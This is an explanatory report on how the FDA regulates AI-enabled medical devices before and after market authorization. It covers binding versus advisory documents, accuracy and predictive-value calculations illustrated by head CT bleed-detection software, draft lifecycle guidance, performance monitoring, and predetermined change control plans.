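# FDA oversight of medical AI after approval: performance monitoring and the risk in individual cases

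## How the FDA regulates AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States (premarket oversight) and continues to regulate those devices once they are on the market (postmarket oversight). A growing number of devices rely on artificial intelligence. The FDA calls a product an AI-enabled device if at least one of its functions uses an AI model, a mathematical construct that generates a prediction or inference from new data. According to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the FDA's system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely unchanged. That assumption suits AI-enabled devices poorly because their makers often plan to alter them during use. The FDA therefore promotes a total product life cycle approach,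 or lifecycle approach, which covers a device's design, approval, use, change and withdrawal.

Software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding is a typical AI-enabled device. For example, a technologist scans the head of a patient who has come to an emergency department after a fall. The software analyzes the images and, if it finds signs of blood inside the skull, alerts a radiologist, who can read that scan ahead of others in the queue. Such bleeding can kill within hours. If the software misses a bleed, the radiologist reads the scan in the usual order, while a false alarm makes other patients wait longer.

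The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, which it updated on September 4, 2026, according to its news page, *CDRH New*. That version has 1,614 entries, according to Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*. About 76% of them are in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service names cardiology and neurology as the other main fields. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the list through the end of 2025, which found few devices in many specialties that make up a substantial part of clinical work in the United States. Authorizations have grown steeply, from 10 in the first decade after 1995 to 253 in 2024 alone, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The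 list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and a device whose summary comes out late is not added until a later update.

### Which documents bind

Much of what the FDA has written about AI has no legal force, and whether a statement is binding depends on the kind of document it comes from.

| Document | Who writes it | Legal force | Example |
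|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Binds makers and the FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Regulation | The FDA, under a statute | Binds makers and the FDA | The rule for radiology triage software |
| Final guidance | The FDA | None; recommends | Clinical decision support software, January 2026 |
| Draft guidance | The FDA | None; proposes recommendations for comment | Lifecycle management of AI-enabled devices, January 2025 |
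| Discussion paper | The FDA | None; asks the public for views | Generative AI devices, August 2026 |

Guidance has more practical weight than the table suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), a company need not follow guidance if its own approach satisfies the statute and the regulations, but FDA employees may depart from guidance only with appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement. A company that follows the recommendations can therefore predict how its reviewers will respond, and it avoids having to justify a different approach. In guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and the FDA may write "must" only when describing a statute or regulation.

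A draft guidance has even less force, because the FDA may revise it after reading the comments or issue a second draft. The 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices has "Not for Implementation" on every page. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

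### When software is a medical device

The statute defines a device by its purpose. It covers products, software included, "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treatment or prevention, in the wording that Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes. Whether the software uses AI makes no difference. In December 2016 Congress narrowed the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which took out software for hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, patient records, and the storage or display of data. It also took out some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that give clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. This last exclusion is the difficult one. To qualify, a software function has to meet four criteria:

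1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a practice guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that person recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

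These criteria are set by law, but the FDA's interpretation of them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is a recommendation. The agency issued the document on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29. It had not asked for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

Under the first criterion, the guidance treats a single measurement, such as a laboratory blood glucose result, as medical information. It treats a stream of measurements, such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor, as a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern remains a device. The third criterion requires software to support a clinician's judgment. A list of possible treatments does this, but in the FDA's view a single specific diagnosis or instruction does not. Under the 2026 version,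 however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so its maker depends on a policy that the agency could withdraw.

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA considers urgency because a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning behind a recommendation. The guidance links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. The agency removed urgency from its reading of the third criterion but kept it for the fourth (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA webinar slides).

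The head CT software fails the first criterion because it analyzes an image. Software that doesn't analyze images can still be a device. In one of the guidance's examples, software combines a radiologist's reported findings with other patient information and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. The FDA treats it as a device because its output is specific and urgent. The concession does cover software that drafts a report summary, with a suggested diagnosis, from a radiologist's own findings, but not if the software also analyzes the image. The Congressional Research Service describes the update as somewhat deregulatory, but the update changed little for image-reading software, which makes up most of the FDA's list.

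### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Makers of devices in every class have to follow general controls, which include registering with the agency, reporting certain failures and running a quality system. For class II, the FDA usually adds special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Most AI-enabled devices are in class II. Devices can reach the market by three main routes.

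**510(k) notification.** The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. According to the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a device with AI can be equivalent to a predicate without it if the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. By July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices (96%) had taken this route, by FDA Law Blog's count.

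**De Novo classification** is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The maker has to show that general controls, with special controls where needed, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A successful request creates a new device type, and makers of later devices of that type can use the 510(k) route by citing the first device as a predicate.

Class III devices generally need **premarket approval**, the most demanding of the three pathways. The maker must use clinical evidence to show reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective.

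The FDA "clears" a device through 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a class III device. Most AI devices that news stories call "FDA-approved" have been cleared, not approved.

Once the FDA has classified a new type of device through De Novo, later products of that type can be cleared through 510(k), as happened with radiology triage software. On February 13, 2018, the FDA placed the first such product, Viz.ai's ContaCT, in class II through De Novo, and an FDA order (2020) later added the device type to its regulations. In April 2020, the agency cleared CuraRad-ICH, another product of that type, through 510(k), according to its letter to the maker.

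The regulation for this type of software, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), allows it to notify clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but not to mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. Ordinary care remains the default for every patient. The maker must show that the software triages effectively, for example by shortening the time until a radiologist reviews urgent scans. If the head CT software also outlined and described the suspected bleed, it would fall under a separate rule for detection and diagnosis software, and its maker would have to show that readers perform better with the software than without it.

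In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several of these software types from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The agency refused on April 1, 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, its main reason was that clearance of one device does not show that the maker's methods will suit the next. In one category of image-analysis software, the FDA had first put on hold every submission it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of those makers already had an authorized product. This evidence comes from an agency defending its own review, and Carey does not report how serious the deficiencies were, but it suggests that experienced makers still need checking.

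The 510(k) route does not generally require proof that patients fare better with a device. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices to registered prospective trials. Three had evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde searched public registries and publications, so the count misses any unpublished tests that makers submitted to the FDA. Devices without evaluations of patient outcomes can still have had thorough accuracy testing.

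### Quality system rules

Besides reviewing individual products before they are sold, the FDA regulates how device makers work. Its quality system rules are binding and appear in Part 820 of its regulations. The current version, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on February 2, 2026, and replaced the older requirements largely by adopting ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers. A company must keep documented procedures for designing and validating its products, controlling suppliers, handling complaints and correcting the causes of problems, and FDA inspectors can check whether it follows them. According to the agency's *Product Classification* entry for radiology triage software, this type of device is not exempt from good manufacturing practice, the older name for these duties. If a hospital complains that the head CT software missed a bleed,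 the maker therefore needs a procedure for evaluating the complaint. However, the regulation does not set a minimum accuracy for AI models in use.

### How accuracy is measured

To say how often the software is right, someone first has to establish the truth about each scan. The best available determination of that truth is the reference standard. For head CT it might be the agreed reading of several experienced radiologists who have not seen the software's output. Testers then compare the output with the reference standard over many scans and calculate two figures:

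- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with a bleed whom the software flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without a bleed whom it leaves unflagged.

A model that detects bleeds typically gives each scan a score, and the maker sets the threshold above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but also produces more false alarms.

A radiologist who receives an alert has a different question: how likely is it that this alert is right? The answer is the **positive predictive value**, the share of flagged patients who really have a bleed. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and also on **prevalence**, the share of all scanned patients who have a bleed:

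PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and two hospitals each scan 1,000 patients. The first is a trauma center where 30% of the patients scanned have a bleed. The second scans many people with minor injuries, and 5% of its patients have one.

| | 30% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
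| Patients with a bleed | 300 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 270 | 45 |
| Patients without a bleed | 700 | 950 |
| False alerts | 70 | 95 |
| All alerts | 340 | 140 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 32% |

Both hospitals use the same software. About four in five alerts are correct at the first hospital, but only about one in three at the second, where few patients have a bleed and the many without one produce most of the alerts. As prevalence falls, the absence of an alert becomes more reliable. Of the patients without an alert, 95% have no bleed at the first hospital and more than 99% have none at the second.

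A hospital therefore cannot assume that the predictive value from a maker's test will hold for its own patients. Test sets often contain an unusually high share of patients with the disease, because a maker would otherwise need an enormous number of scans to find enough of them. The rule for detection and diagnosis software allows this enrichment so that important groups have enough cases, but a predictive value calculated on an enriched set will be too high for ordinary practice.

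The formulas for sensitivity and specificity do not include prevalence, but both measures can still differ between hospitals because thin bleeds are harder to find than large ones and image quality varies between scanners. The triage rule therefore requires enough test cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, with confidence intervals (ranges that express statistical uncertainty). These intervals are wide for small subgroups. If the software finds 45 of 50 bleeds on images from one scanner model, its measured sensitivity there is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%.

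## What the FDA proposes at each stage of a device's life

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA generally requires another submission if a maker needs to change a device after the agency has reviewed it. The lifecycle approach also covers the time between submissions, when an AI-enabled device can become less accurate even though its software stays the same. If a hospital buys a new CT scanner, for example, the head CT software will receive images unlike those it was trained on and may miss more bleeds.

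The FDA explained how this approach would apply to AI in draft guidance issued on January 7, 2025. Most of the draft concerns marketing submissions, which are makers' applications to sell a device. The FDA would therefore receive nearly all the documents at one time, before sale, although some describe what the maker plans to do years later. In this respect the proposal is closer to a single check than its name suggests. Reviewers could read a plan for monitoring the device, but the draft creates no routine for sending them the results.

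| Stage | Parts of the submission | What reviewers would learn about the head CT software |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Risk assessment, data management, model description | Which hospitals' scans trained the model, and what could go wrong |
| Validation | Data management, validation | How many bleeds it finds in scans from other hospitals |
| Finished device | Device description, model description, user interface and labeling, public summary | Which scanners it works with, and what an alert means |
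| After sale | Performance monitoring, cybersecurity | How the maker would notice a fall in accuracy |

The recommendations do not bind device makers, but some restate or interpret existing legal duties. The difference between a recommendation and a legal duty matters most for labeling, risk management and monitoring.

### Device description, user interface and labeling

In the device description, the maker explains what the device does and where it fits into care. The maker of the head CT software would state that the software uses AI, list the compatible scanners and scanning protocols, and describe the clinicians who will receive alerts and the training they need. The maker would also compare the software's degree of automation with ordinary care. If hospitals can adjust the alert threshold, the FDA wants to know who may change it, whether a change applies to one patient, one site or a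 whole hospital network, and how users can see the current setting.

The maker should also show reviewers the user interface, for example through screen images, sample reports or a recorded demonstration. Makers often use on-screen wording or warnings to control a risk, and reviewers can't judge these without seeing them.

Labeling, which includes the user manual, is one area where the law already makes demands. FDA regulations require adequate directions for use. For a prescription device, this means enough information for a licensed practitioner to use it safely and for its intended purpose. In the draft, the FDA suggests that a maker could partly satisfy this duty by explaining the model. The specific contents are recommendations, and they include:

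- what the software takes in, what its output means and how much it automates;
- the sources, size and demographic makeup of the development and test data;
- performance results with confidence intervals, both for important subgroups and for each threshold that users can select;
- known limitations, such as a rare type of bleed that appeared in only a few training scans;
- instructions for installation, and for monitoring where safe use depends on the hospital's own checks.

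Installation instructions can prevent errors unrelated to the model's quality. In one of the FDA's examples, a hospital and a device maker both have data labeled "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records self-reported sex.

The FDA also suggests that makers put a model card, a short, structured account of a model's purpose, performance, data and limitations, in the labeling or the public summary. The draft contains an outline and a completed card for fictional software that screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Makers don't have to use this format or include a card at all. The agency cites research in which model cards increased users' understanding and trust, though greater trust helps patients only if the device is good.

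### The device risk assessment

The FDA recommends that each submission include a risk management file consisting of a plan, a risk assessment and a report. It refers makers to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and to AAMI CR34971, a companion document on applying that standard to AI. Both are voluntary, but the FDA formally recognizes them, so makers that follow them are using a method FDA reviewers already know.

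Under ISO 14971, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Harm includes the effects of delayed or incorrect treatment. Including these effects is essential for products like the head CT software, which can injure someone only through what clinicians do, or fail to do, after they see its output or receive none.

The maker first lists hazards and the sequences of events through which each could injure a patient. It then estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be and compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk set in its own plan. If a risk is too high, the maker has to reduce it. Under the standard, the first choice is a safer design, followed by protective measures such as alarms, with warnings and instructions as a last resort. The maker then checks that each control works and hasn't introduced a new hazard. After sale, it continues to collect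 information that might show its estimates to be wrong.

The maker should do this for both normal and fault conditions, a phrase the draft quotes from the FDA's 1996 explanation of its quality system rule. In a normal condition, the device works as its maker designed it but can still cause harm. For example, software that detects bleeds with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten. In a fault condition, something has failed, such as the connection between the scanner and the software. In the 1996 text, the FDA also tells makers to include risks from user error in both conditions.

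An assessment of the head CT software might contain entries like these, which are illustrations and not the FDA's own:

| Type of risk | What happens | Possible harm | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal condition | The model gives a thin bleed a score below the threshold | The patient waits in the ordinary queue | A lower threshold |
| Fault condition | Part of the scan fails to arrive, and the software analyzes the rest | A bleed in the missing images raises no alert | A check that rejects incomplete scans and notifies staff |
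| User error | A radiologist takes the absence of an alert to mean that there is no bleed | The radiologist reads the scan less carefully | Screen wording and training that the maker has tested with radiologists |
| Missing information | An administrator raises the threshold without telling the radiologists | They expect the software to catch more bleeds than it does | A display of the current setting |

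The FDA gives special attention to the risks from missing, unclear or misunderstood information. Users of an AI-enabled device may not know that it works less well for some subtypes of a disease, and they often can't follow the reasoning behind an output, so they may not notice when the device performs badly. The FDA wants makers to consider these risks for everyone who deals with the device, including the people who install and maintain it.

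A maker that relies on information to control a risk should show that users can find and apply that information. The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly or skipping it could cause serious harm. For critical tasks, it refers makers to its separate guidance on human factors validation, which has intended users try out the finished device. For other tasks, makers may choose their own usability tests. The FDA also warns that displays meant to explain an output, such as a heatmap over an image, can seriously mislead users if the maker hasn't designed and tested them well.

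According to the FDA, telling users about a significant clinical risk may not control it adequately, even if they understand the warning. Suppose the head CT software often misses bleeds in patients with metal implants. Even if the manual says so, staff may not remember the warning when a patient with an implant arrives at night. It would be safer if the software rejected such scans and alerted staff that it had not analyzed them.

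The device risk assessment covers hazards across all the device's patients but doesn't give the probability that the software is wrong about a particular patient.

### Data management and model development

The FDA regards an AI model as part of a device's mechanism of action, so it wants to know how the maker collected, labeled and divided the data behind the model. One concern is that a model can learn a pattern unrelated to disease. If most of the training scans with bleeds came from one trauma center, the model might learn to recognize that center's scanner. It would then score well on scans from the same hospitals and fail elsewhere. The FDA gives a similar example from dermatology, in which a ruler appears in photographs of melanomas.

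Test data from the same hospitals can hide this kind of error because the misleading pattern is present there too. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that makers keep the test data from the model's developers. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. It also expects makers to justify using data from other countries, where patients and medical practice may differ. Makers can clean training data by removing incorrect or incomplete records, but they should process test data only as the finished device would process data in use, because further cleaning would make the test easier than ordinary practice.

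The maker should also explain how it established the reference standard and how uncertain that standard is. For the head CT software, the maker would report how many radiologists read each scan, what information they had, how often they disagreed and how it settled their disagreements. If experienced radiologists disagree about many thin bleeds, the measured sensitivity for thin bleeds depends partly on whose readings serve as the reference standard.

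The FDA asks makers to describe the model in enough detail that a competent AI practitioner could produce an equivalent one. The description covers the model's architecture, its training, any pretrained model it builds on, the choice of threshold, and any calibration of the output. Calibration matters if the software shows radiologists a probability. This part of the submission stays largely confidential, because makers can leave trade secrets out of the public summary.

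### What "validation" means

AI developers often use "validation" for the stage at which they adjust a model or choose between versions. The FDA instead uses the definition in its quality system rules at the time, under which validation is objective evidence that "requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". Confusing the two could mislead a reviewer. If developers try 20 versions of the head CT model on the same scans and keep the best, its score on those scans will usually be too high, because it scored best partly by chance. The FDA asks makers to call this work "tuning" and to report validation results from data not used for tuning.

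Before the validation study begins, the maker should decide how to run and analyze it and what would count as success. For a diagnostic device, the FDA generally wants the maker to compare a confidence limit with the performance goal, not just the measured value. Suppose the goal for the head CT software is a sensitivity above 80%. If the software finds 90 of 100 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and the software passes. If it finds 45 of 50, as in the earlier scanner example, the interval starts at about 79%, and the software fails.

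Accuracy can also look better than it is if the software rejects difficult cases. Many devices check image quality and reject poor images. Suppose the head CT software receives 100 scans with bleeds, rejects 10 as too blurred and finds 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 90% if the maker leaves out the rejected scans, and 81% in the worst case, where they all count as misses. The FDA recommends that makers report both the share of rejected cases and the worst-case result, since a scan that appears low-quality may just be a hard one.

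What the study should measure depends on the device's role. For software that works largely by itself, the model's own accuracy may be the main evidence. When clinicians interpret the output, the FDA gives more weight to how their performance with the device compares to their performance without it. Makers of image-reading aids usually test this in a reader study, in which radiologists read cases with and without the aid.

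The FDA also wants results by subgroup, because an average can hide poor performance in one group. If the head CT software finds 92% of 900 bleeds on newer scanners and 70% of 100 bleeds on older ones, its overall sensitivity is about 90%. At a hospital with only older scanners, it would miss about 30% of bleeds, rather than the 10% implied by the overall figure. The FDA's list of subgroups generally includes sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment.

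A maker should include "reasonable numbers" of patients from each subgroup, a term the FDA doesn't define. It needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. In the FDA's fictional Disease X study, only 75 of the 25,000 patients (0.3%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. If 20% of them have the disease, as in the study overall, the device's sensitivity for the group would be calculated from only 15 patients, and missing one more of them would lower it by almost seven percentage points. Results from so few patients can reveal a large failure, but they can't establish that the device works equally well for everyone.

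### Performance monitoring

The FDA argues for monitoring because the conditions of use change after a device is sold, so earlier testing may not be able to control every risk. It says changes in patients, disease patterns and input data can cause performance to drift. Users may not notice the decline, especially if the process is highly automated. They may also miss it if the device predicts a later event, because a different clinician may see the outcome. The agency acknowledges that makers can't fully control the places where their devices operate and that a change in the data doesn't always endanger patients. It asks makers to assess whether each change affects safety or effectiveness.

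A monitoring plan may include the following parts:

- **Measuring performance.** The maker describes how it will collect and analyze data to find changes in the model's performance and judge their effect on safety.
- **Watching for causes.** For the head CT software, these might be a new scanner, a rise in the share of older patients, missing images, or radiologists who have begun to ignore alerts.
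- **Software maintenance.** The maker describes how its software processes will keep track of the device where hospitals use it.
- **Responding.** The maker plans how it will deliver updates and corrections in good time. Some changes need a new submission and others don't, and a change control plan can cover some of them in advance.
- **Telling users.** Hospitals should learn the results of the monitoring and what the maker has done about any problem.

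The FDA doesn't recommend a particular performance measure, a minimum number of cases or a threshold for the fall in accuracy that should trigger action. This allows for very different devices, but a maker could follow a plan that covers every heading and still detect a problem late.

The Disease X model card gives some idea of the monitoring the FDA has in mind. Before using the software for all its patients, a hospital runs it for a month to find integration problems and measure its performance on a subset of patients. Afterward, an automated system calculates performance every six months and emails the hospital and the maker if the result is outside the expected range. Hospitals can also see anonymized reports of successes and failures at other sites. The example doesn't specify how the system would learn whether each patient has the disease. Confirming Disease X requires an echocardiogram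 (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and many patients with a negative result from the software might never have one, so missed cases could go undetected.

The draft makes two separate recommendations about monitoring plans. Makers in general should have one as part of their quality system. They should include it in the marketing submission if they choose to rely on monitoring to control a risk and to help show that the device is safe and effective. Whether the FDA can insist on seeing a plan depends on the route to market:

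| Route | When the FDA may require a plan |
|---|---|
| 510(k) | Generally not, except in certain circumstances or where a special control for the device type calls for one |
| De Novo | When it is needed to control the risks of the new device type; the FDA may then make it a special control for later devices too |
| Premarket approval | When the FDA makes it a condition of approval |

Most makers would decide for themselves whether to submit a plan, since 96% of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list came through 510(k). The maker of the head CT software would probably have that choice too, because the special controls for radiology triage software concern testing and labeling.

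Some duties in this part of the draft are already law. The FDA's quality system rules require makers to manage the risk of undesirable performance changes. Parts 803 and 806 of its regulations require them to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the agency, as well as some corrections and removals of devices. The FDA cites these two parts when it writes that makers "must monitor device performance", but they don't require makers to measure sensitivity at any set interval.

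FDA reviewers generally don't check compliance with the quality system rules when they consider a 510(k) submission. The agency proposes to look at parts of a maker's quality system at that stage in some cases, to see whether it can keep the device's performance adequate.

### Cybersecurity and the public summary

An attacker could make a model less accurate without causing an obvious breakdown. In data poisoning, someone inserts false or altered data into a model's training data. In model evasion, someone modifies an input so that the model misclassifies it, for example by changing a head CT image so that a bleed gets a low score. The FDA asks makers to explain how they protect against such attacks. At a minimum, they should test the device with malformed inputs and have testers try to break into it.

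One recommended defense is adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to deceptive inputs so that it learns to resist them. This can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the FDA asks makers to describe how they manage the trade-off. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already imposes cybersecurity duties on makers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. The draft's AI-specific advice is meant to help makers meet those duties.

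The law also requires a public summary for most authorized devices. The FDA recommends that the summary state that the device uses AI, name the type of model, describe the development and test data, report the uncertainty of the results and explain how the maker will update the model. A hospital considering the head CT software could then check whether the test patients and scanners resembled its own.

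In the Disease X summary, the FDA translates the results into numbers of patients. The fictional device has 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, it correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136, which gives a positive predictive value of 55%. At a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, that value would be about 21%. The summary states the 20% prevalence it used, so readers can recalculate the value for their own patients.

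### Objections to the draft

The FDA received 46 comments on the draft guidance, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled medical devices* (Eglovitch, 2025). The two main device industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), asked for extensive revisions. MDMA wanted a second draft with a new comment period.

Both associations argued that the FDA had written the guidance for complex models and should limit it to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The argument has some merit, because the draft's definition of a model is broad enough to include a simple regression formula, and a request for details of neural network training makes little sense for a small decision tree. The FDA also notes that many of the recommendations may be specifically relevant to machine learning, particularly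 deep learning. But a simple model isn't necessarily low-risk. A short formula that predicts sepsis can harm patients if its maker tested it on the wrong population, and its accuracy can fall as patients and treatments change. The FDA could ask for fewer technical details about simple models and keep its recommendations on representative data, subgroups and monitoring.

MDMA also complained of duplication, for example in cybersecurity. The draft does repeat advice from other FDA guidance, although the threats to training data and models are specific to AI. AdvaMed's related complaint, that the FDA didn't fully acknowledge its existing rules on risk management and quality systems, is less convincing, because the draft has a subsection on the quality system rules and cites them repeatedly when it discusses monitoring.

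The Combination Products Coalition, which focuses on products that combine a device with a drug or biologic, asked the FDA to clarify which parts of the guidance apply to makers' internal processes. The request is sound, especially for monitoring, because the FDA recommends that makers in general have a monitoring plan but that only some submit it, and a maker could easily confuse the two recommendations.

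The American College of Radiology wanted more oversight, pointing out that the FDA encourages monitoring without requiring it and doesn't clearly describe mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. This is true of the draft, but guidance can't create a binding duty, so a general requirement would need a regulation, a special control or a condition of approval. The FDA could still recommend intervals and triggers for action in the final version. The college also wanted the agency to review makers' plans for helping each clinical site validate the software, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR seeks enhancements to FDA AI risk management guidance*. The draft covers local testing mainly in its model card material.

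Other medical groups were more favorable. The American Medical Association urged the FDA to finalize the guidance because it would give physicians more information about the devices they use. AMIA (2025), the medical informatics association, praised the guidance's overall approach but asked for clear guidelines on algorithm updates and on systems that continue to learn.

### Status of the guidance

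The FDA had not finalized the guidance by early December 2026, almost two years after it issued the draft. The agency had planned to publish the draft in fiscal year 2024 but missed that deadline, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

Each year, the FDA's device center divides its planned guidance between an A-list of priorities and a B-list of documents it will publish if resources permit. The final AI guidance was not on the A-list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In April 2026, the center's director, Michelle Tarver, told a conference that the center was reviewing the comments and still planned to publish a final version, MedTech Dive reported. The center had lost staff in the previous year, including experts in AI and digital health, although some later returned.

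The guidance is on the A-list for fiscal year 2027 (October 1, 2026, to September 30, 2027). It is one of seven final documents on that list, according to Taylor. The FDA accepted comments on its priorities until November 30. The A-list is a statement of the center's intentions and doesn't commit it to a date. The final version will need new legal references because the draft cites quality system provisions that the FDA replaced in February 2026.

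## Changes authorized in advance

The FDA's guidance on change control plans is final, unlike its 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, and a statute supports it. These plans address a problem with updates. Retraining on scans from more hospitals or newer scanners can make an AI model more accurate, but the maker of a 510(k) device has to file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker of a class III device generally has to file for any change that affects either one. These rules cover good effects as well as bad, so retraining can trigger them even if it improves the model.

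A new submission takes months, and hospitals use the older model in the meantime. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studied 168 devices from 2024 and found a median of 151 days between submission and clearance for 510(k) devices. Some makers may avoid updates altogether. In the European Union, an update can trigger a new assessment of the device, and the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell products with a model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

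### The statute and the guidance

The FDA introduced the idea of a change control plan in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section of the U.S. Code, a maker doesn't need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorized. The section applies to medical devices generally, with or without AI, and it sets several conditions:

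- The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product authorized by promising to improve it.
- A 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.
- The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes, and may require the plan to provide for notification if the device doesn't function as intended.
- Only the version from before the planned changes can serve as a predicate for other devices.

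FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued on December 4, recommends what a plan should contain. The agency reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the newer version has the same three parts for a plan and the same basic limits.

Makers don't have to submit a plan. But if a maker with an FDA-authorized plan releases a significant change without following the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the statute. Selling such a device is illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker may still skip a planned change or file an ordinary submission for it.

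### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind, supporting more scanner models, or improving results for a subgroup of patients the device already covers. A plan to "improve the model over time" would be too vague. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether all hospitals will receive the same version.

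In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It also sets the acceptance criteria before it has any results. The FDA lets the maker choose the numerical thresholds and reviews them with the rest of the plan. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance also has no validation thresholds for tests in which a large language model judges the output. The maker should produce the same evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but it keeps that evidence in its own records.

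The third part, the impact assessment, compares the device after each change with the unmodified device, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the planned tests keep the device safe. It also covers the cumulative effect of the changes and how they could affect one another. For example, retraining the head CT software and lowering its alert threshold might each add a tolerable number of false alerts, but together they could add so many that radiologists begin to ignore the alerts.

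This arrangement depends heavily on the maker's quality system, because the maker judges its own test results. The FDA must refuse a plan for a class III device if the maker's manufacturing methods or controls violate the quality system rules. For a 510(k) device, it can refuse on this ground only if the violation is substantially likely to pose a serious risk to health. If a plan has problems that the maker can't resolve, the FDA may authorize the device without the plan.

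### An update for a new scanner

Suppose the FDA has cleared the head CT software, together with a plan, for scanners from two manufacturers. The maker now wants to support a third manufacturer's scanner, whose images look slightly different. The guidance has a similar example, in which software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays is retrained to work with additional X-ray machines. The plan for the head CT software might contain the following, with invented details:

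- **Change:** The maker will support additional scanners that meet stated limits for image resolution and slice thickness. Every hospital will receive the same version, at most once a year.
- **Data:** The training scans and test scans will come from different hospitals. Three radiologists who haven't seen the software's output will set the reference standard, and the developers will have no access to the test scans.
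- **Retraining:** The developers will adjust the existing model without changing its architecture or the alert threshold.
- **Tests:** The new version must meet set limits on the new scanner, and must not lose more than five percentage points of sensitivity on the older ones.
- **Release:** Hospitals will receive a notice and a revised manual with results for each scanner. The maker will restore the previous version if serious problems appear.

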